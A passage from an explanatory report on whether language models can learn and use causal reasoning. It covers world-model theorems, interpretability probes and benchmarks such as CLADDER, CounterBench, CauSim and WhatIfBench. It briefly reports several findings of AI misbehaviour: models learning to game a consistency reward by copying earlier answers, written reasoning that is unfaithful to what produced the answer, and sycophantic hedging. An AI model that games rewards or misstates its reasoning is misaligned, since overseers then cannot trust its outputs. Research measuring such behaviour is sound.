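Adding an assumption can narrow the range further. If the course never leaves anyone without a job they would otherwise have had, the figure for group B is exactly 60%. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that their theorem doesn't make causal inference impossible, since most of the field consists of working out which combinations of assumptions and data are enough to answer a question. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) likewise say in *Causal Inference* that the subject requires assumptions beyond those of purely associational analysis. Human statisticians need such assumptions as much as machines do, so premise 2 depends on whether a machine can get them from any source.

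### Curve fitting and causal parrots

Pearl (2018), who dismissed deep learning as "curve fitting", lists seven tasks that researchers have accomplished with causal models but that he thinks associational learning systems cannot do. The theorem supports him in the case of the employment office's risk scorer, which has only a table of records and no causal assumptions.

Language models are a harder case because they learn from text rather than a table of measurements. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) accept that the theorem seems to rule out causal inference by such models at any scale, but they describe a possible exception, in which the data itself contains the causal assumptions.

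They illustrate this with the finding that countries that eat more chocolate win more Nobel prizes per head. Suppose wealth explains this, and half of all countries are rich. A country eats a lot of chocolate if it is rich and a coin lands heads, and wins many prizes if it is rich and another coin lands heads. Then a quarter of all countries win many prizes, but half of the chocolate-eating ones do. Someone with only these figures might expect that making a country eat more chocolate would give it a 50% chance of winning many prizes, but the right answer is 25%. Someone who has read that wealth explains both can work this out without an experiment.

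Zečević and colleagues express this with a "meta" causal model, whose variables are facts about another causal model. The article about wealth is an observation at the meta level, but it contains the answer to a question about intervention at the level of chocolate and prizes. They conjecture that language models are "causal parrots", meaning that whenever one answers a causal question correctly, it does so because the fact was in its training text and reciting it was the best way to reduce its training error.

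They didn't prove the conjecture. They say a proof would require identifying the meta model that generated the causal facts in the training text and showing that those facts were the best answers from the standpoint of training, which they consider infeasible or at least extremely difficult. They tested only whether models from GPT-3 to GPT-4 give correct answers. Some questions were about made-up things with names like "Quab" and "Blaong". If a model is told that one made-up thing causes a second and the second causes a third, and it correctly answers that the first causes the third, it can't be reciting a fact about Quabs. It may have learned a pattern for linking such sentences, but if that counts as reciting, so does a good deal of what we normally call reasoning.

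They also suggest, on philosophical grounds, that learning from measurements that temperature falls with altitude can count as understanding, whereas reading it in an encyclopaedia can't. By this standard, people understand very little. Most caseworkers who believe that training can help jobseekers, for example, have never run a trial of it, and got the idea from teachers, colleagues and reports. Reliability is a stronger concern, because text also contains many false causal claims, and training a system to continue text doesn't automatically make it favour a trial report over a rumour.

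Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) give a similar explanation for failures on counterfactual questions in *Better Think Thrice*. They claim that training covers only the "factual" part of the space of possible questions. This seems too strong, since ordinary text is full of suppositions, including legal judgments about what would have happened and proofs that start from a false assumption.

### What text contains

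Text from the web is purely observational in one sense, because the developer who collects it doesn't intervene on what people write. But many web pages report what happened when someone else intervened, and some explain which hidden factors the experiment ruled out. If a page reports that an office allocated places on a course by lottery, and that 80% of the winners found work compared with 50% of the losers, a reader learns something about the effect of the course. That is knowledge about an intervention, which belongs to the second rung of the ladder.

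The causal hierarchy theorem concerns what can be inferred about a fixed set of variables from data about those same variables. A trial report is data about the intervention $do(X=1)$, even though the reader obtained it passively. So a system trained on passively collected text isn't necessarily limited to association, and the theorem doesn't rule out its learning to represent causes.

A language model that learns about causes from text gets second-hand knowledge, limited to what somebody has studied. Nobody has published what a new course in a particular town will do for a particular group of people. The model could recall results for similar courses and adjust them, as an economist would, but the quality of the adjustment would depend on how well the model reasoned. It would have to run a trial to find out the effect for itself.

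### Learning to experiment by imitation

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that an agent could learn how to run experiments just by studying experiments that others have run, as long as it can intervene once its training is over. Their formal argument divides the task in two. The agent first follows a procedure guaranteed to reveal the causal structure, such as changing each variable in turn, and then uses what it has found to pursue a goal. It can learn both parts from demonstrations, because the causal information it needs about a new system will come from its own experiments.

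The experiment used a simulated world with five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed in every episode. An expert program changed each variable in turn to work out the links, then took the best action to raise whichever variable it had been told to maximise. The learning agent never acted during training and only learned to predict the expert's actions.

The researchers also ensured that D never influenced E in the training data, even indirectly, although the two could be correlated because something else affected both. In the test, D was the strongest influence on E, so an agent that had only memorised which variables influenced E would have failed. The trained agent experimented, discovered the link and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than any of four simpler ones, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest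 value or relying on correlations. It couldn't do this when the researchers let it observe but not intervene.

In a harder version, only five of ten variables were relevant, and a cue showed which ones. The agent learned to experiment only on those five, even with combinations it had never seen. Lampinen and colleagues also report that a language model with 70 billion parameters, trained only to predict the next word, could extend an experimental strategy to new cases after seeing a few examples with explanations and reasoning.

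This is good evidence against the view that passive training can only produce passive skills. But the demonstrations contained an expert's interventions, so the agent learned from much richer material than an employment office's records. The agent could also freely set any variable to any value. An office can't experimentally give some jobseekers a disability or take away their childcare, and it may have no right to run many of the experiments it could.

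### What a robust system must have learned

The arguments so far show that a system could learn about causes. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that, under certain conditions, a system must have learned about them.

The theorem concerns an agent that makes a decision and gets a score, which depends on the decision and on the state of the world. The world then changes in a specified way, such as a rise in the value of one variable. The agent is told what has changed but can't retrain. Its "regret" is how far its expected score falls short of the best possible. According to the theorem, if an agent has low regret under a sufficiently large set of such changes, its decisions determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects the score. The approximation becomes exact as regret approaches zero.

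One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a new ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes some side effects. To keep judging correctly who is at high risk, without a period of trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI that could match the doctor would need to know this too.

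The idea behind the proof is to look for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent guesses whether a jobseeker will have a job in a year, and scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. We want to know what it has learned about the probability $q$ of a job if the office puts everyone on the course. We tell the agent that with probability $p$ the office will do this, and that otherwise every employer in town will close and nobody will have a job. The overall probability of a job is then $pq$, and the best guess switches from "no job" to "job" when $pq$ passes one half. If the agent switches at $p = 0.625$, then

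$$q = \frac{0.5}{0.625} = 0.8$$

We then repeat the exercise for the case where the office puts nobody on the course. If the agent now switches at about 0.83, the corresponding probability is 0.6, so its guesses alone imply that the course causes a 20-percentage-point increase in the chance of a job.

An agent that is good but not perfect might switch slightly too early or too late. If its regret is never more than 0.05, the estimate of 0.8 could be anywhere from about 0.76 to 0.84. Richens and Everitt prove that, in general, such errors grow in proportion to regret while regret is small. An imperfect agent may therefore miss weak causal links.

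The theorem has two main technical conditions. Some changes in the world must alter the best decision, since otherwise an agent could do well by always doing the same thing. The decision must also not affect the parts of the world that the score depends on. Guessing whether someone will find work meets the second condition, but giving her a place on a course does not. So the theorem as proved doesn't cover the kind of decision that matters most to the jobseeker. Richens and Everitt expect that the theorem could be extended, because they used the second condition mainly to simplify the proofs.

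### How much the theorem settles

The theorem's most demanding requirement is robustness, which means the agent has to do well after changes to any variable that affects its score, including variables it can't observe. Nobody has shown that any actual language model or risk scorer meets this requirement for decisions about people, and the theorem doesn't establish whether one does. Richens and Everitt do expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still have learned a causal model, though a less complete one.

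The theorem also supports part of the sceptic's case, because it implies that if the training data can't reveal the causal structure, no training method can guarantee robustness. Suppose an office's records show that unemployment and poor health go together. A new clinic should raise employment if poor health causes unemployment, but not if unemployment causes poor health. Without further information or assumptions, a system that has only these records can't be guaranteed to forecast well after the clinic opens.

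Even a complete success would leave gaps that matter for judging people. The theorem recovers a model that answers questions about interventions. Richens and Everitt suggest that robust agents must have causal models that can support formal definitions of concepts such as harm. But the no-effect and flipping models give the same answers about every intervention and different answers about whether the refused woman would have had a job. Without further assumptions, an agent could therefore have everything the theorem guarantees and still not know whether someone was harmed under the comparative definitions.

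The guarantee also covers only what affects the agent's score. If a hospital scores its software on cost, the software may have to learn what drives cost, but the theorem gives no reason to think it will learn about suffering that doesn't affect cost. A good causal model also doesn't make the objective a good one. Richens and Everitt prove that someone with the right causal model can find the best decisions for any objective that depends on the variables in the model. A benefits office could therefore use the same model to help people into work or to get them to give up and stop claiming.

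### Agents with many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a companion result about agents that can pursue many different goals in one environment. "World model" here means the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the agent's action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds that researchers also use the term for learned simulators, video generators and several other kinds of system.

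The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see which one it is in, it can eventually get from any state to any other, and the probabilities stay fixed. Someone gives the agent a goal made up of as many as $n$ steps, and its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. If this holds for a suitable set of goals, one can work out each probability $P$ from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

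$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.11 if the agent can handle goals of 50 steps, and about 0.024 if it can handle 1,000. So an agent that reliably carries out long plans must have learned its environment in detail, although it may have learned little about rare events.

The proof again relies on forced choices. An agent in the employment office might be told to send a hundred reminders and to commit at the start to getting either at most 30 replies or more than 30. Its choice shows which result it treats as more likely. One can estimate the reply rate by moving the dividing line until the choice changes. Richens and colleagues tried a version of their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The method recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed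 completely at some goals.

They also prove that an agent need not have learned a world model if its goals cover only what happens immediately after its next action. Such an agent can make the best choice for every goal of this kind without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. A lot of decision software accounts for nothing beyond this immediate result, so the theorem gives us no reason to think it has a model of what happens to people afterwards.

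The agents in the two theorems need different amounts of causal knowledge. An agent may know exactly how its reminders affect jobseekers' confidence and attendance without knowing which of these influences the other. That can be enough to achieve any goal while conditions stay the same. But if something else starts to affect confidence, the agent will need to know whether attendance will change too. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

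Their proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, and no employment office does. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to compute a model. But an agent's success at long tasks in one setting is evidence only of what it has learned about that setting. A system that can carry out a week of programming must have learned a lot about software, but that doesn't show it has learned how a benefit cut affects a family.

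Richens and colleagues show that the agent "contains" a world model in the sense that its behaviour encodes one. They do not show that the agent uses the model to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what it knows. A critic who thinks a causal concept must be something inside the system will therefore want other evidence.

### Looking inside networks

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and then turns these into an output. Researchers can search the activations for a representation of something specific, such as whether a jobseeker took a course. This search can lead to three distinct findings.

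The information may be decodable, which means that a second, usually simple, model called a probe can learn to extract it from the activations. Decodability is weak evidence on its own, because the probe might be computing the information itself. Richens and colleagues note that it can be ambiguous whether the world model is in the agent, the probe or the two together.

The network may also use the information. To test this, researchers change the relevant activations and see whether the output changes too.

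Finally, the network may use the information in a way that correctly reflects what causes what. A risk scorer can use course attendance without doing this. In the earlier example of keen jobseekers, those who took the course found work more often, although the course had no effect. A network trained on those records would use attendance to make accurate forecasts, but it would be wrong about what happens if the office gives someone a place. One could test a language model by telling it that a woman has a job. It should then raise its estimate of the chance that she took a course that helps people find work, but not if it is told that the office simply handed her the job.

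The best-known experiment on whether a network uses its internal representations involves the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and others trained a GPT-type network to predict legal moves. According to Richens and Everitt, the network developed a representation of the board, which later work found to be a simple linear one. When Li's team altered the activations to represent a different position, the network's predicted moves changed to suit it. This worked even for positions outside the training data, so the network can't merely have been matching games it had seen.

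Richens and colleagues distinguish representing a board from representing how boards change, and they reserve the term "world model" for something that predicts what an action will do. They also worry that evidence from altering activations can be circular, because researchers who assume that an agent will respond well to any such alteration have in effect assumed that it has a causal model. Researchers can avoid this assumption by measuring the responses, but then they learn only about the alterations they tried. Othello also has exact rules, and the moves completely determine the board, so finding a representation of the board is much easier than finding one of why people lose their jobs.

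In other experiments, networks have made accurate predictions without having a coherent model. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on directions for taxi rides in New York. The networks nearly always proposed legal turns, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from their output included streets that don't exist, and some of the networks performed badly when the researchers forced them to take detours. In later work, Vafa and others trained a network on simulated orbits. It predicted the planets' positions well, but when the researchers trained it further to predict forces, its answers implied a law of gravity quite unlike Newton's.

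These failures are compatible with the theorems, because a network can predict familiar routes well without being robust to detours. They also suggest how an employment office should test its software. Good forecasts on last year's records are like legal turns on familiar routes. The office would learn more by checking whether the forecasts stay accurate after the equivalent of a detour, such as a factory closure or a change in who gets a place on the course.

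## What do tests of causal reasoning in language models show?

A system trained on text could have learned to represent causes. Researchers have tested for this since at least 2023 by asking language models causal questions and counting the right answers, and scores have risen a lot. But a model can get a causal question right by remembering the answer, working it out, or using clues in the wording, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

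### The early tests

Emre Kıcıman and colleagues ran some of the first broad tests in 2023. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) reports that GPT models did better than earlier methods on counterfactual questions. But these questions were simple. A typical one described a single event and asked what would have happened without it, which someone can answer just by knowing what usually follows from such events.

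Zhijing Jin and others published two harder tests in the same year. One of them, Corr2Cause, gives a model information about which variables are correlated and tests whether it can work out which causal conclusions follow. The models they tried did little better than guessing. Extra training helped, but the gains largely disappeared when the researchers reworded the questions or renamed the variables.

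Their other test, CLADDER, is a program that writes questions. It picks a causal structure and some probabilities, calculates the answer, and turns these into a short story that ends with a yes-or-no question. It covers ten types of question from all three rungs of Pearl's ladder. Anyone can run the program to get new questions, which a model can't have memorised. When Jin and colleagues replaced the nouns with nonsense words, the scores barely changed, which seemed to rule out recall of everyday facts.

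Early models scored only slightly above chance on CLADDER, and its creators doubted that language models could reason reliably about causes. Later models do far better. On a new set of 9,866 questions, GPT-3.5-turbo gets 55.5% right and GPT-4 gets 71.0%. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, gets 94.7% when set to work through each problem before answering. Many researchers have cited CLADDER results as evidence that language models can do formal causal inference.

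### One question and two ways to answer it

Here is a question in the style of CLADDER, with the story moved to the employment office:

*Keenness affects who takes the course and who gets a job. The course affects who gets a job. Nothing else matters. Among jobseekers who aren't keen, 30% get a job without the course and 40% with it. Among keen jobseekers, 60% get a job without the course and 70% with it. Half of all jobseekers are keen. Will taking the course increase the chance of getting a job?*

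As in the earlier example of keen jobseekers, the proper solution averages over how keen jobseekers are in general:

$$P(Y \mid do(X=1)) = 0.5 \times 0.40 + 0.5 \times 0.70 = 0.55$$

$$P(Y \mid do(X=0)) = 0.5 \times 0.30 + 0.5 \times 0.60 = 0.45$$

The course raises the chance of a job by 10 percentage points, so the answer is yes.

The quick way is to notice that the question asks about an "increase" and that its second number, 40%, is higher than its first, 30%. This also gives yes, but it ignores keenness, so it can give the wrong answer. If the course lowered keen jobseekers' chances from 60% to 40%, the overall chance of a job would be 40% with the course and 45% without it. The right answer would then be no, but the quick way would still give yes.

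CLADDER seldom produces questions that the quick method gets wrong. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, plotted the first two numbers of each question of this type and found that they separate the yes answers from the no answers almost perfectly, even though some of the questions contain as many as seven numbers.

### A simple program that nearly keeps up

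To see how many questions such patterns could answer, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a standard method that combines the votes of many small decision trees. They gave it only superficial features of each question, such as its length, the first, second and last probabilities, which of them was larger, and whether phrases like "increase" or "instead of" appeared. The forest had no information about what caused what beyond what those features happened to reveal. It answered 87% of the questions correctly, more than any of the language models did without reasoning switched on.

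Language models can learn the patterns too. Clarke and colleagues trained four open models on 16,000 questions from CLADDER, which the models had probably never seen before. All four scored above 94% after training, up from between 52% and 64%. The largest has about ten times as many parameters as the smallest, yet they improved at about the same rate, which suggests that they were learning something easy.

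Commercial models may have had similar practice. CLADDER has been public since 2023, more than 20 other studies have used its data, and copies have spread across the web. Clarke and colleagues also cite a report that o4-mini, an OpenAI model, produced CLADDER-style text without being asked. Companies don't publish their training data in enough detail for outsiders to check. Using new questions prevents a model from memorising the answers, but it could still learn the patterns of the program that generates them.

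This is a good reason to distrust the overall scores. But the shortcut explanation fits the detailed results less well than it fits the overall ones.

| System | CLADDER, all questions | Collider bias | Deterministic counterfactuals | CounterBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.8% | 100% | 48.6% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.5 without reasoning | 81.4% | 56.9% | 70.1% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% | 94.5% | 94.0% | 50.3% |
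| GPT-5.6 Sol without reasoning | 84.4% | 73.1% | 72.2% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning | 93.5% | 69.7% | 93.4% | 52.1% |

A deterministic counterfactual is a question about whether the outcome of a chain of events, described without probabilities, would have occurred if one event had been different. The forest does no better than chance on these questions, while GPT-5.5 with reasoning gets 94% right, so the forest's features don't explain the model's accuracy. The model may be using subtler patterns that only a language model picks up, but someone would have to identify those patterns to support that explanation.

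Collider bias is the reverse case. Suppose an employer interviews people who have either good grades or long experience. Among those interviewed, people with worse grades will tend to have more experience, because otherwise they wouldn't have got an interview. A collider question reports a correlation of this kind and asks whether one thing affects the other. In CLADDER it never does, so whether the right answer is yes or no depends only on how the question is phrased, and the forest gets every one right. If the language models had thoroughly learned CLADDER's patterns, they should probably know this one, which is the easiest. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol gets only about 70% of these questions right, and GPT-5.2 with reasoning gets 59%. This counts against the shortcut explanation for those two models, but the scores aren't strong evidence of causal reasoning either.

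Switching on reasoning also raises GPT-5.5's overall score by 13 points. This makes sense if the model is doing arithmetic, which is easier when it can work through the steps. The gain would be harder to explain if the model were only comparing two numbers, which shouldn't take much reasoning.

### Deleting what the calculation needs

Clarke and colleagues next removed parts of the questions. In the employment example, they would delete the statement that nothing else matters, or the sentences about what affects what, or both. Across five frontier models, accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

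Strictly speaking, the example has no definite answer without those sentences. Keenness might be a result of the course rather than a reason for taking it, in which case averaging over it in the same way would be a mistake. So a model that answered only fully specified questions would have to refuse this one.

But most people would answer anyway, because they know that keen people sign up for courses and would fill in the missing structure without noticing. A model could do the same with CLADDER's ordinary stories. A small drop in accuracy therefore shows that a model didn't need the stated structure, but not whether it guessed the structure sensibly or never used any. Making the same deletions in the questions with nonsense words would help distinguish these two cases, because background knowledge is no use there.

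The researchers then deleted numbers that the calculation requires. They expected accuracy to fall to 50%, but the models stayed 11 to 21 points above it. This sounds damning, but a good reasoner who had to guess would also beat 50%. Suppose the only number left is that 70% of people who take the course get a job. The missing figure for everyone else could be anything, but it's more likely to be below 70% than above it, so the best guess is that the course helps. If both figures were equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%, then someone who could see only one of them, $p$, would be right with an average probability of

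$$\int_0^1 \max(p,\, 1-p)\, dp = 0.75$$

which is 25 points above chance. CLADDER's numbers don't follow this simple distribution, and the argument doesn't apply when all the numbers are gone. In that case the story itself still helps. Clarke and colleagues found that knowing which story a question comes from is often enough to predict the answer. A model could know this from CLADDER, or could know in general that, say, smoking is bad for you. The second would be recall of a causal fact, which isn't reasoning but isn't a quirk of the test either.

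In the most worrying experiment, researchers deleted one word or fragment at a time from test questions. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 runs, but got it wrong nearly every time when "hard" was removed from "hard-working". It got an almost identical question right in only 8% of runs, and deleting any one of several unimportant words raised this to nearly 100%. No sensible method of solving the problem would behave like this. However, the experiment seems to have used GPT-5.2 without reasoning. With reasoning, the same model gets 99% of this type of question right, and it would be useful to know whether it is still this fragile.

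### The same models on another test

If models had learned to reason about causes, they should also do well on similar problems from other sources. Clarke and colleagues tried CounterBench, a different team's set of 1,200 counterfactual questions about things with abstract names. The commercial models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, about the same as the 50% expected from guessing. The random forest, trained only on CLADDER, scored 79.1%.

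At face value, this result is the strongest evidence in the study that high CLADDER scores don't reflect a general ability. But it is very odd that these models get similar scores, because they differ enormously on almost everything else. GPT-3.5-turbo scored lowest and GPT-4o highest, and GPT-5.5 with reasoning fell between them. The task may be beyond all of them, or something may be wrong with the test or with how the researchers ran it.

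The prompt, which asked for a one-word answer, may explain part of the result but probably not all of it. A one-word limit would handicap a model that needs to write out its working, but it shouldn't stop GPT-5.5 from reasoning before it answers. Older models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 also scored about 50% in the test's first trials, where prompts designed to improve their reasoning mostly helped only a little.

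The forest can't do causal reasoning, so its score of 79% means that superficial features predict many of CounterBench's answers, a weakness similar to CLADDER's. The score also means that the answer key isn't random. Perhaps the models systematically interpret some questions differently from the people who wrote them, or perhaps they can't follow the logic once the style changes. Having a few competent people solve a sample of the questions, and then reading the models' working on the ones the models got wrong, would do much to settle this.

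Clarke and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are the most likely explanation for high scores on CLADDER, and that anyone who claims more must first rule them out. The second conclusion seems sounder than the first. A score of 95% is evidence of reasoning only if a model that couldn't reason would probably have scored lower, and the forest and the retrained open models show that such a model might have scored just as high. This makes the score uninformative, but it doesn't show that the model can't reason, just as an exam with leaked answers doesn't prove that the students who passed it know nothing.

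Their suggested remedies would help with either conclusion. Researchers could keep a question generator secret, base one on real systems whose patterns are worth learning, or at least compare every language model with a simple program trained on the same public data.

### Can one check the working instead?

A natural response is to stop counting answers and look at how the model got them. There are problems with this in both directions.

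A model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer. *RFEval* (2026) gave twelve open models an argument for some answer, then compared the argument's position with the positions taken later in each model's output. The stated reasoning was unfaithful in 49.7% of outputs, and a model's accuracy was a poor guide to how faithful its reasoning was. A correct derivation is therefore encouraging but doesn't prove that the model relied on it.

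The opposite problem is that graders reject good reasoning. Paul He and colleagues address this in *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (2026). Suppose the answer key says $P(Y \mid do(X=1))$ and a model writes $\sum_k P(Y \mid X=1, k)\,P(k)$. These are equal under the causal structure in the employment example, but a grader who looks for a matching expression will mark the model wrong. A symbolic checker can recover such correct answers by using the rules of causal inference to test whether one expression follows from the other. This helps when the answer is a formula, but it wouldn't help with a test like CounterBench, where the answer is yes or no.

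Lin and colleagues test models without an answer key. They ask a model a question, change something in it and ask again, then undo the change and ask a third time. The first and third answers should match. For example, a jobseeker who sends 4 applications a week for 3 weeks sends 12. If she had sent 5 a week, she would have sent 15. When they change the rate back to 4, the answer should be 12 again. A model that makes the same arithmetic mistake both times still passes, so the check measures consistency under changes separately from accuracy.

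The researchers tested fairly small open models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families. On school maths problems, most were accurate more often than they were consistent, which the researchers take as a sign of memorisation. On short computer programs, they were generally consistent more often than they were accurate. However, a model can pass the consistency check by copying its first answer. When Lin and colleagues used consistency as a training reward, they had to stop training early to keep models from learning to do this. Asking the three questions separately, and passing on only the previous answer each time, prevents such copying but takes more computation.

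### Teaching models to calculate

If current models reason badly about causes, it may just be because they haven't been trained on causal problems. Good training data is scarce, since real experiments are expensive and nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. A developer can avoid both problems by writing a structural causal model as a computer program, which can be run with any change and will give the right answer for its simulated world every time.

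*CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) uses language models to write such programs, adding one variable at a time, up to ten. Most of the training variables have meaningless four-letter names, so ordinary knowledge doesn't help. The model being trained sees the whole program, what happened, and a question about a change. It has to predict every variable, not just the one in the question, so lucky guesses are much rarer than on a yes-or-no test. The researchers keep the correct solutions, train the model on them, and move on to larger systems.

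Training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on new questions of this kind from 14.7% to 39.2%, compared with 44.7% for GPT-5.5. On systems with medical variables, which it hadn't trained on, its accuracy rose from 18.3% to 31.1%, while GPT-5.5 reached 60.9%. It also improved on medical problems written in ordinary language and on problems from other researchers' data sets. A somewhat larger model improved even when it trained on simulators it had written itself.

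GPT-5.5's 44.7% is far below its 94.7% on CLADDER, but this test is much stricter because a model must get every variable in a system right. Suppose a model gets each variable right 85% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of getting all $n$ variables right is $0.85^n$, which is 85% for one variable but only 20% for ten. The average over all sizes from one to ten is about 46%. A low score here is therefore compatible with getting most individual steps right, but one shouldn't trust such a model to trace a change through a large system unaided.

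The transfer to other problems is the most interesting result, because a model that had only learned the quirks of one simulator shouldn't improve elsewhere. But the gains on medical systems were about half as large, and Astorga and colleagues say their results don't guarantee that the model has learned causal mechanisms that apply everywhere. They also note that the comparison with GPT-5.5 doesn't account for differences in computing power. Chen, Chen and Lu report large gains from a similar approach in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026), but according to Clarke and colleagues, they didn't investigate whether the models had learned to reason or had found shortcuts.

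The employment office's main difficulty is that nobody has given it a complete causal model written as a program. If it had one, it could run the program instead of having a language model do this kind of calculation.

### Designing a study when nobody supplies the causes

In *InterveneBench*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026) test something closer to that difficulty. They collected 744 published social science studies of real policies, such as tax reforms and student loans. A model gets a description of the policy, its setting and the aim of the research, but no causal diagram or equations. It has to propose a way to find out what the policy did, including what to measure, which assumptions the method needs, and how to test them.

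Suppose some towns introduced a training course last year and others didn't. Comparing their employment rates now would be misleading if the towns with the course were already richer. A common solution is to compare the changes in employment. If employment rose by 6 percentage points in towns with the course and by 4 in the others, the estimated effect is 2 points. This assumes that employment would have risen equally in both groups without the course. Anyone who proposes the method should state this assumption and check whether employment in the two groups moved together in earlier years.

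The best model that Shi and colleagues tested, GPT-5.1, scored 0.578 out of 1 overall and chose the right type of statistical model 49.3% of the time. Dividing the work among specialised agents, which proposed theories, chose methods, wrote code and criticised the results, raised scores by up to 25.1%.

These numbers are hard to interpret. The reference answer for each question is the design the published study used, but social scientists often disagree about the best design, so a model could lose marks for a reasonable alternative. Language models also extracted the reference designs from the papers, though four experts with graduate training in economics and public policy reviewed them. The scores could also be too high, because some of the published studies may have been in a model's training data, which should make the test easier. Models newer than GPT-5.1 may do better, but a high CLADDER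 score would be weak evidence of that, because CLADDER supplies the information that a model has to come up with in this test.

### Open questions about what might have been

Most counterfactual questions that people care about come without a diagram or an agreed answer. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) built a test called WhatIfBench from 220 such questions, for example what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. They collected candidates from sites such as Quora and an alternate history forum, and discarded nearly two thirds. Just over half of the 220 concern science and technology, and most of the rest concern history and society.

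Models answer in free text, and each answer gets two scores. For the first, GPT-5.4 breaks the answer into claims and diagrams which claims the answer presents as causes of others. It then checks each causal link against the text, and the score is the share of links that the text clearly supports. For the second, GPT-5.4 grades the answer against a list of requirements written for that question, such as sticking to the premise, covering the main mechanisms and admitting uncertainty.

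GPT-5.5 did best, averaging 64.62% across the two measures. Claude Opus 4.7 came second with 59.11%, and the other four models, from Google, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, scored between 52% and 56%. All six scored lower on the first measure for history and society than for science. Wang and colleagues conclude that even fluent stories often have fragile causal processes, with missing steps and a tendency to drift from the premise.

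As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the first score doesn't measure whether the causal links are true. An answer that said, "Without smartphones, people would have bought more newspapers, and this would have caused more earthquakes," could get full marks because both links are explicit. A more sensible answer that left an obvious step unstated could get fewer. An answer can also lose marks because GPT-5.4 makes mistakes when it draws the diagram.

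The second score comes closer to measuring quality, but it's still one language model's rating of another's essay, and the grader came from the same company as the winner. The ranking may still be right, but it would be more convincing if a different company's model, or some historians, had produced a similar one. GPT-5.5's score of 64.62% doesn't mean it got about two thirds of the questions right, because the questions have no right answers.

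Models can also fail at counterfactuals by not committing to an answer. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) had models classify counterfactual claims as valid, invalid or conditional on something unstated. On 100 ambiguous items, GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" 92% of the time. It rejected only 20% of the invalid claims, compared with 75% for GPT-4-Turbo, a much older model. Smaller models tended instead to invent mechanisms that the text didn't support.

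"It depends" was the right answer for the woman who lost the lottery for a place on the course. But for the woman in group B who was refused a place and is still unemployed, a trial was enough to conclude that she would probably have found work if she had taken the course. If a model gives both women the same cautious answer, neither learns anything from it.

### What this means for an office that uses a language model

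There is good evidence that language models can recall what they have learned about causes. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered 90% to 100% of causal questions correctly when the text they were given agreed with what they had learned in training. A caseworker who wants to know what usually helps people with long career gaps could reasonably start by asking a model. It's riskier to ask it to read a file and identify why a particular person lost her job. Zhao and colleagues describe studies in which GPT models inferred causal links that didn't exist, possibly because people write "this led to that" much more often than they write that two events were unrelated. If the file mentions a divorce and then a dismissal, the model may connect them. Some Qwen models make the opposite error, answering that there isn't enough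 information when there is. Accuracy also falls sharply when the text is long and the model has to judge how much each of several causes contributed, as most files require.

With reasoning switched on, the best models can probably solve small, fully specified formal problems using a better method than the known shortcuts. The results on deterministic counterfactuals are hard to explain otherwise. But this isn't established, and until someone explains the CounterBench scores, it isn't safe to assume that the ability carries over to other formats. An office could test this cheaply by writing a few dozen problems in its own words, including some where a shortcut gives the wrong answer, and keeping them off the internet.

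There's no good evidence that current models are reliable on open-ended counterfactuals about real people, and little evidence about how unreliable they are. WhatIfBench grades essays about smartphones, and Zhao and colleagues note that few tests use material like medical records or legal case files. A model might explain fluently why a course would have got a particular woman a job, but the caseworker can't tell from these scores how often such explanations are right.

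## How do language models judge harm, blame and permission?

A caseworker who asks a language model about a file often needs both a causal and a moral judgement, such as whether an official's mistake caused a claimant to lose her benefit and whether the official is to blame. Psychologists have used short stories for decades to study how people make these judgements, and researchers can give the same stories to a model.

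### A merry-go-round and 205 other stories

*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first systematic comparisons of human and model judgements. It uses 144 stories about causes and 62 about what is morally permissible, taken from 24 cognitive science papers. In one story, a merry-go-round horse can carry only one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy, who isn't allowed on, climbs up too, and the horse breaks under their combined weight. People tend to say that Billy caused it to break, although it wouldn't have broken without Suzy's weight either. As in the story of the receptionist's pens, they pick out the person who broke a rule.

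Two experts labelled each story for features that the original papers had studied. For the causal stories, these include whether the outcome needed two events or only one, whether the person knew the relevant facts, whether a norm was a rule or just what usually happens, and whether somebody acted or failed to act. Nie and colleagues then collected yes-or-no answers to each story from 25 people. They counted 75 of the 206 stories as ambiguous because between 40% and 60% of people said yes.

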